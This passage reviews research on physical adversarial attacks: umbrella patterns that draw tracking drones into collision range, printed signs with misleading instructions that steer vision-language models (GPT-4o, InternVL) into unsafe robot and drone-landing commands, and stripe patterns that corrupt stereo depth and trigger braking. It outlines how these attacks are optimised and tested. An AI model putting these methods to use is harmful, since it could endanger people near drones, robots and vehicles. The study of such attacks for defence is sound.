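Some camera drones can follow a person at a fixed distance. A tracker draws a box around the person, and the controller moves the drone to keep that box the same size. If the box shrinks, the controller flies the drone closer, as if the person had walked away. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) exploited this with patterns printed on an umbrella, which make the tracker shrink its box to a small part of the umbrella.

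A pinhole camera model gives the distance at which the drone stops. Let $d_0$ be its starting distance, $\lambda$ the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and $r$ the size of the shrunken box relative to the umbrella. The box regains its original size at

$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$, a drone that starts 10 metres away stops at 3 metres. To bring it closer, the pattern has to make $r$ smaller as the drone approaches. A pattern with a fixed $r$ stalls, much as patch 1 did in the lane-centring example.

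Xie and colleagues therefore rendered the umbrella at a series of decreasing distances and optimised one pattern over all of them. They used EOT for the remaining variation, randomising the viewing angle by up to 5 degrees, the rotation by up to 20 degrees, and the colour and lighting. They fixed the distances in advance, so they optimised for an expected path and did not simulate how the drone responds to the current pattern.

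In tests on recorded video with known trackers, EOT alone scored an average of 33.9% over a range of success thresholds. A printed photograph of a person scored 36.0%, and EOT with the series of distances scored 53.6%. The optimised pattern had a clearer advantage over the photograph when both the person and the place were new, scoring 34.0% against 12.6%.

For the first physical test, Xie and colleagues built a drone with a known tracker. For safety, someone carried the drone forward instead of flying it, until the tracker's box regained its original size. This closes the loop but leaves out delays, wind and the drone's own motion. They repeated the test from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres.

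Both patterns made with the series of distances brought the drone within half a metre in all seven runs, while none of the four made without it did so in any run. This is good physical evidence that an attacker gains by preparing for the views that a successful attack creates. The study also counts stops within 9 metres as successes, but these are weaker evidence because some runs started closer than that.

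Xie and colleagues then tested three consumer drones whose internals they did not know. The drones flew themselves, so the loop was fully closed. Each made ten flights. One started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never made contact. The other two, which normally follow from about 2 metres, came within half a metre in six and eight flights respectively. None of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests.

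Only one of the printed patterns worked on these products. It looked roughly like a standing person and was made without the series of distances. Patterns made with the series worked best against a known tracker but transferred less well to unfamiliar ones, where they scored an average of 4.0% in digital tests, compared with 13.1% for patterns made without it.

A second pattern with similar colours also failed on the consumer drones, so neither colour nor the umbrella itself explains the result. But Xie and colleagues report no flights with a printed photograph of a person. The successful pattern resembled one, so it's unclear how much the optimisation contributed.

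### Signs that a vision-language model reads

Some robots use a vision-language model to decide what to do, and these models can read text in images. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) attacked such models with legible signs that contain a misleading instruction. The attack needed only the model's answers, not its weights.

A separate language model proposes short phrases and revises them based on the target's responses. The search then draws random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the most successful, and shifts its sampling towards them. The score is the number of images in which the target gives the attacker's intended answer. Like GRAPHITE, the label-only attack described earlier, this method maximises success over many views directly, without a surrogate objective.

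Optimising over many views also helped the attack work on new images. In one task, GPT-4o had to choose a safe rooftop for a drone to land on. Signs optimised for a single image succeeded in 84% of cases on the images used in the search but only 48% on new ones. Signs optimised over several images succeeded in 73% of cases on the search images and 71% on new ones.

When Burbano and colleagues used an open model's gradients to adjust a sign's colours and position, the results were essentially the same as without them. They also tried a conventional adversarial patch, which succeeded in only 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image. This is weak evidence against patches in general, because they tested the patch on one model and one task, and patches did mislead the vision-language driving models described earlier.

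The physical test used a small robot car with a second robot blocking its path. Burbano and colleagues printed the signs, took photographs with the car's camera and asked each model what the car should do. GPT-4o gave the unsafe command in 88% of cases with the sign on the other robot and 93% with the sign beside the path, compared with 4% without a sign. For the open model InternVL, the figures were 54% and 42%, compared with 17% without a sign. The comparison scenes had no sign, so they don't show how the models would respond to a harmless one.

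These percentages come from photographs, so the robot-car result is open loop, although the paper describes it as end-to-end. The closed-loop result comes from a simulator, where a drone that always chose the safer rooftop without the sign landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs with it. Feedback probably matters less in this task than in lane keeping, because the outcome depends mainly on one choice between two roofs. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

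### Stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two pictures taken side by side. If the lenses are a distance $B$ apart, the focal length is $f$ pixels and the point shifts by $\delta$ pixels between the pictures, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{\delta}$$

Stripes make the shift ambiguous because each stripe looks like its neighbours. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels and $B$ is 12 centimetres. An object 10 metres away then shifts by 12 pixels. If its surface repeats every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match almost as well, which correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

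Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control this error, without the adversarial optimisation described so far. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR (a laser sensor that measures distance), and two commercial cameras. On one camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

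*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a pattern onto the back of a real vehicle. A half-second exposure triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The researchers also demonstrated the attack in CARLA at up to 40 km/h. An attack that only has to trigger braking avoids much of the closed-loop problem, because it succeeds before the attacked vehicle's reaction changes its view.

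Repetition alone is not always enough. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a plainly repeated pattern confined to a patch barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. The University of Florida says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The difference may be because the edges of a patch give the matching algorithm unambiguous points, in which case the result would depend on the pattern's spacing, its position and the algorithm.

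Optimisation may also be necessary for a more ambitious goal, blending a whole object into its background from various viewpoints. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture optimised to do this and reports tests in simulation and on real stereo pictures.

### When an attacker needs EOT

The tests differ in how much of the real problem they include. A dash means that no count is available.

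| Test | Loop | Pattern physically present | Internals known | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four production cars | Open, driven by a person | Yes | No | 90 attack runs |
| Research drone | Closed, but carried by a person | Yes | Yes | 7 per pattern |
| Three consumer drones | Closed | Yes | No | 10 flights each |
| Robot car reading signs | Open, photographs | Yes | No | – |
| Simulated drone landing | Closed | No | No | – |
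| Stereo camera in a driving test | Output triggered braking | Yes | General method only | – |

EOT combines averaging with a gradient, but an attacker may need only one of them, or neither. Averaging helped the landing signs work in new images, but the attack searched only for a phrase and two colours, so it didn't need a gradient. The simplest form of the stereo attack needs neither, because the attacker can predict the error from the geometry.

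Using gradients is easiest to justify when the pattern has to exploit details of a known network. In the replayed drives, for example, the Dirty Road Patch did far better than a plain white line. A secret model may differ in those details, and the results on consumer drones suggest that fitting a pattern closely to the known network can then be a disadvantage. An attacker could optimise over several known models as well as many views, but none of these hardware tests measured how much that would help.

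### How large the practical risk is

The tests on the four production cars are the best evidence that the practical risk is small. Most of the published attacks failed, even though the researchers chose ones that had transferred before. Products vary, so an attacker who can't test a pattern on the target product has little reason to expect it to work.

One could argue that an attacker needs only one vulnerable product. The two successful attacks worked in every run on a car from a leading brand, and other cars of that model probably use the same software. A single umbrella pattern also fooled three different drones. Variety among products is therefore not a dependable defence, though these examples don't show that a typical product is vulnerable.

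Xie and colleagues also argue that attackers could buy a drone and extract its model to get exact gradients. They cite earlier work on reverse engineering but did not try to extract a model from the consumer drones.

A radar or LiDAR measurement could contradict a camera that reports an obstacle at the wrong distance, but an additional sensor may not be enough. Bhupathiraju and colleagues included a stereo-LiDAR model in their tests, and the university reports the same underlying weakness across the sensors, algorithms and models. In the real-car test with injected lane errors, automatic emergency braking failed to prevent the collisions. Neither result rules out a better design, such as one that requires an independent sensor to confirm an obstacle before the car brakes hard.

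Traffic sign recognition may not use extra sensors. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading brands that offer camera-based sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system uses any other source. A map could supply a sign that the camera misses, but only if the map is up to date.

Software can also check whether the camera's results make sense over time. Xie and colleagues tested a check that raises an alarm when a tracked box does not behave like a person. It flagged 60.7% of cases with the ordinary attack but only 2.8% after they optimised the pattern to evade it. A second check, based on body pose, still flagged 52.4% after the same kind of adaptation, but it also flagged 66.3% of cases with a harmless umbrella. These were digital tests with known trackers, so they show what a well-informed attacker could do but do not establish how a commercial drone would respond.

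Some functions are much better protected than others when an attack is in view only briefly. An attack that hides an object has to keep working as the vehicle approaches, and a steering attack has to build up an offset over many frames. A false sign may need to register only once, and the stereo attack needed half a second. A false sign on a display is still less dangerous than hard braking, because the driver can ignore the sign.

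In a UC Irvine statement (2026), Xie says that the use of autonomous drones in public or in law enforcement "should be reconsidered". The flights support concern about the three consumer models, two of which follow at very close range. They are weaker evidence about police drones, which Xie and colleagues did not test. Some police drones have powerful zoom lenses and can track from much farther away.

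The stereo weakness is a concern even if attacks are rare. Sara Rampazzi, who led that research, points out that repeating patterns such as fences can cause the same error by accident. Her team therefore changed the depth estimation to recognise ambiguous matches and suppress the wrong distances, whether the pattern is deliberate or accidental.
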